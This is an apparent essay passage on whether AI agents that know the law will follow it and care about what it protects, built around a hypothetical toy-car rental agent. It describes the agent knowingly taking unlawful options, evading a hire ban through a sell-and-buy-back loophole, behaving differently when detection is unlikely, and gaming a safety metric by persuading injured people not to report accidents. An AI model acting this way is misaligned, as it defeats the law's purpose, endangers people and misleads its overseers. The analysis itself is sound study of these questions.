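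Researchers can test whether a system knows the law separately from whether it follows it. Suppose they put the toy-car agent in 100 invented situations, each with a profitable but unlawful option. When they ask whether the option is lawful, the agent answers correctly in 90 situations. When it runs the business, it takes the unlawful option in 25 situations, eight where it had answered incorrectly and 17 where it had answered correctly. Better legal knowledge could prevent at most eight of the 25 violations. To prevent the other 17, the developers would have to change what the agent does with its knowledge.

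Kolt and colleagues worry that an AI system rewarded only for compliance could satisfy the wording of a law while defeating its purpose, or learn to break the law in ways that tests don't detect. They suggest, among other ideas, that AI systems might adopt Hart's internal point of view, treating law as a standard for their conduct and not just as a source of penalties. Such a system would follow the law even when nobody was checking, which researchers could test by varying the chance of detection.

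That would still fall short of caring about what the law protects, since Shapiro's judge can take the internal point of view while working only for her salary. Here, "caring" only means that the protected interest affects the system's choices even when no rule requires it. Suppose the city now bans hiring out toy cars. The agent starts selling each car to a parent for $20 and buying it back ten minutes later for $15. A court might treat this as a disguised hire, but until one does, the agent can claim to have followed the rule. A clever lawyer might have suggested the same scheme. An agent that cared about the walkers' safety would slow the cars down whether it was hiring them out or selling them.

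Legal text can help a system identify the interest a rule protects, since judges often explain what a rule is for. But Katz and Zamir's experiments suggest that a system can know about a consideration without acting on it, because whether their models took justice into account depended on the instructions. Developers could reward the agent directly for keeping walkers safe, but they would first have to measure safety. If they counted reported accidents, the agent could earn the same reward by persuading injured people not to report them.
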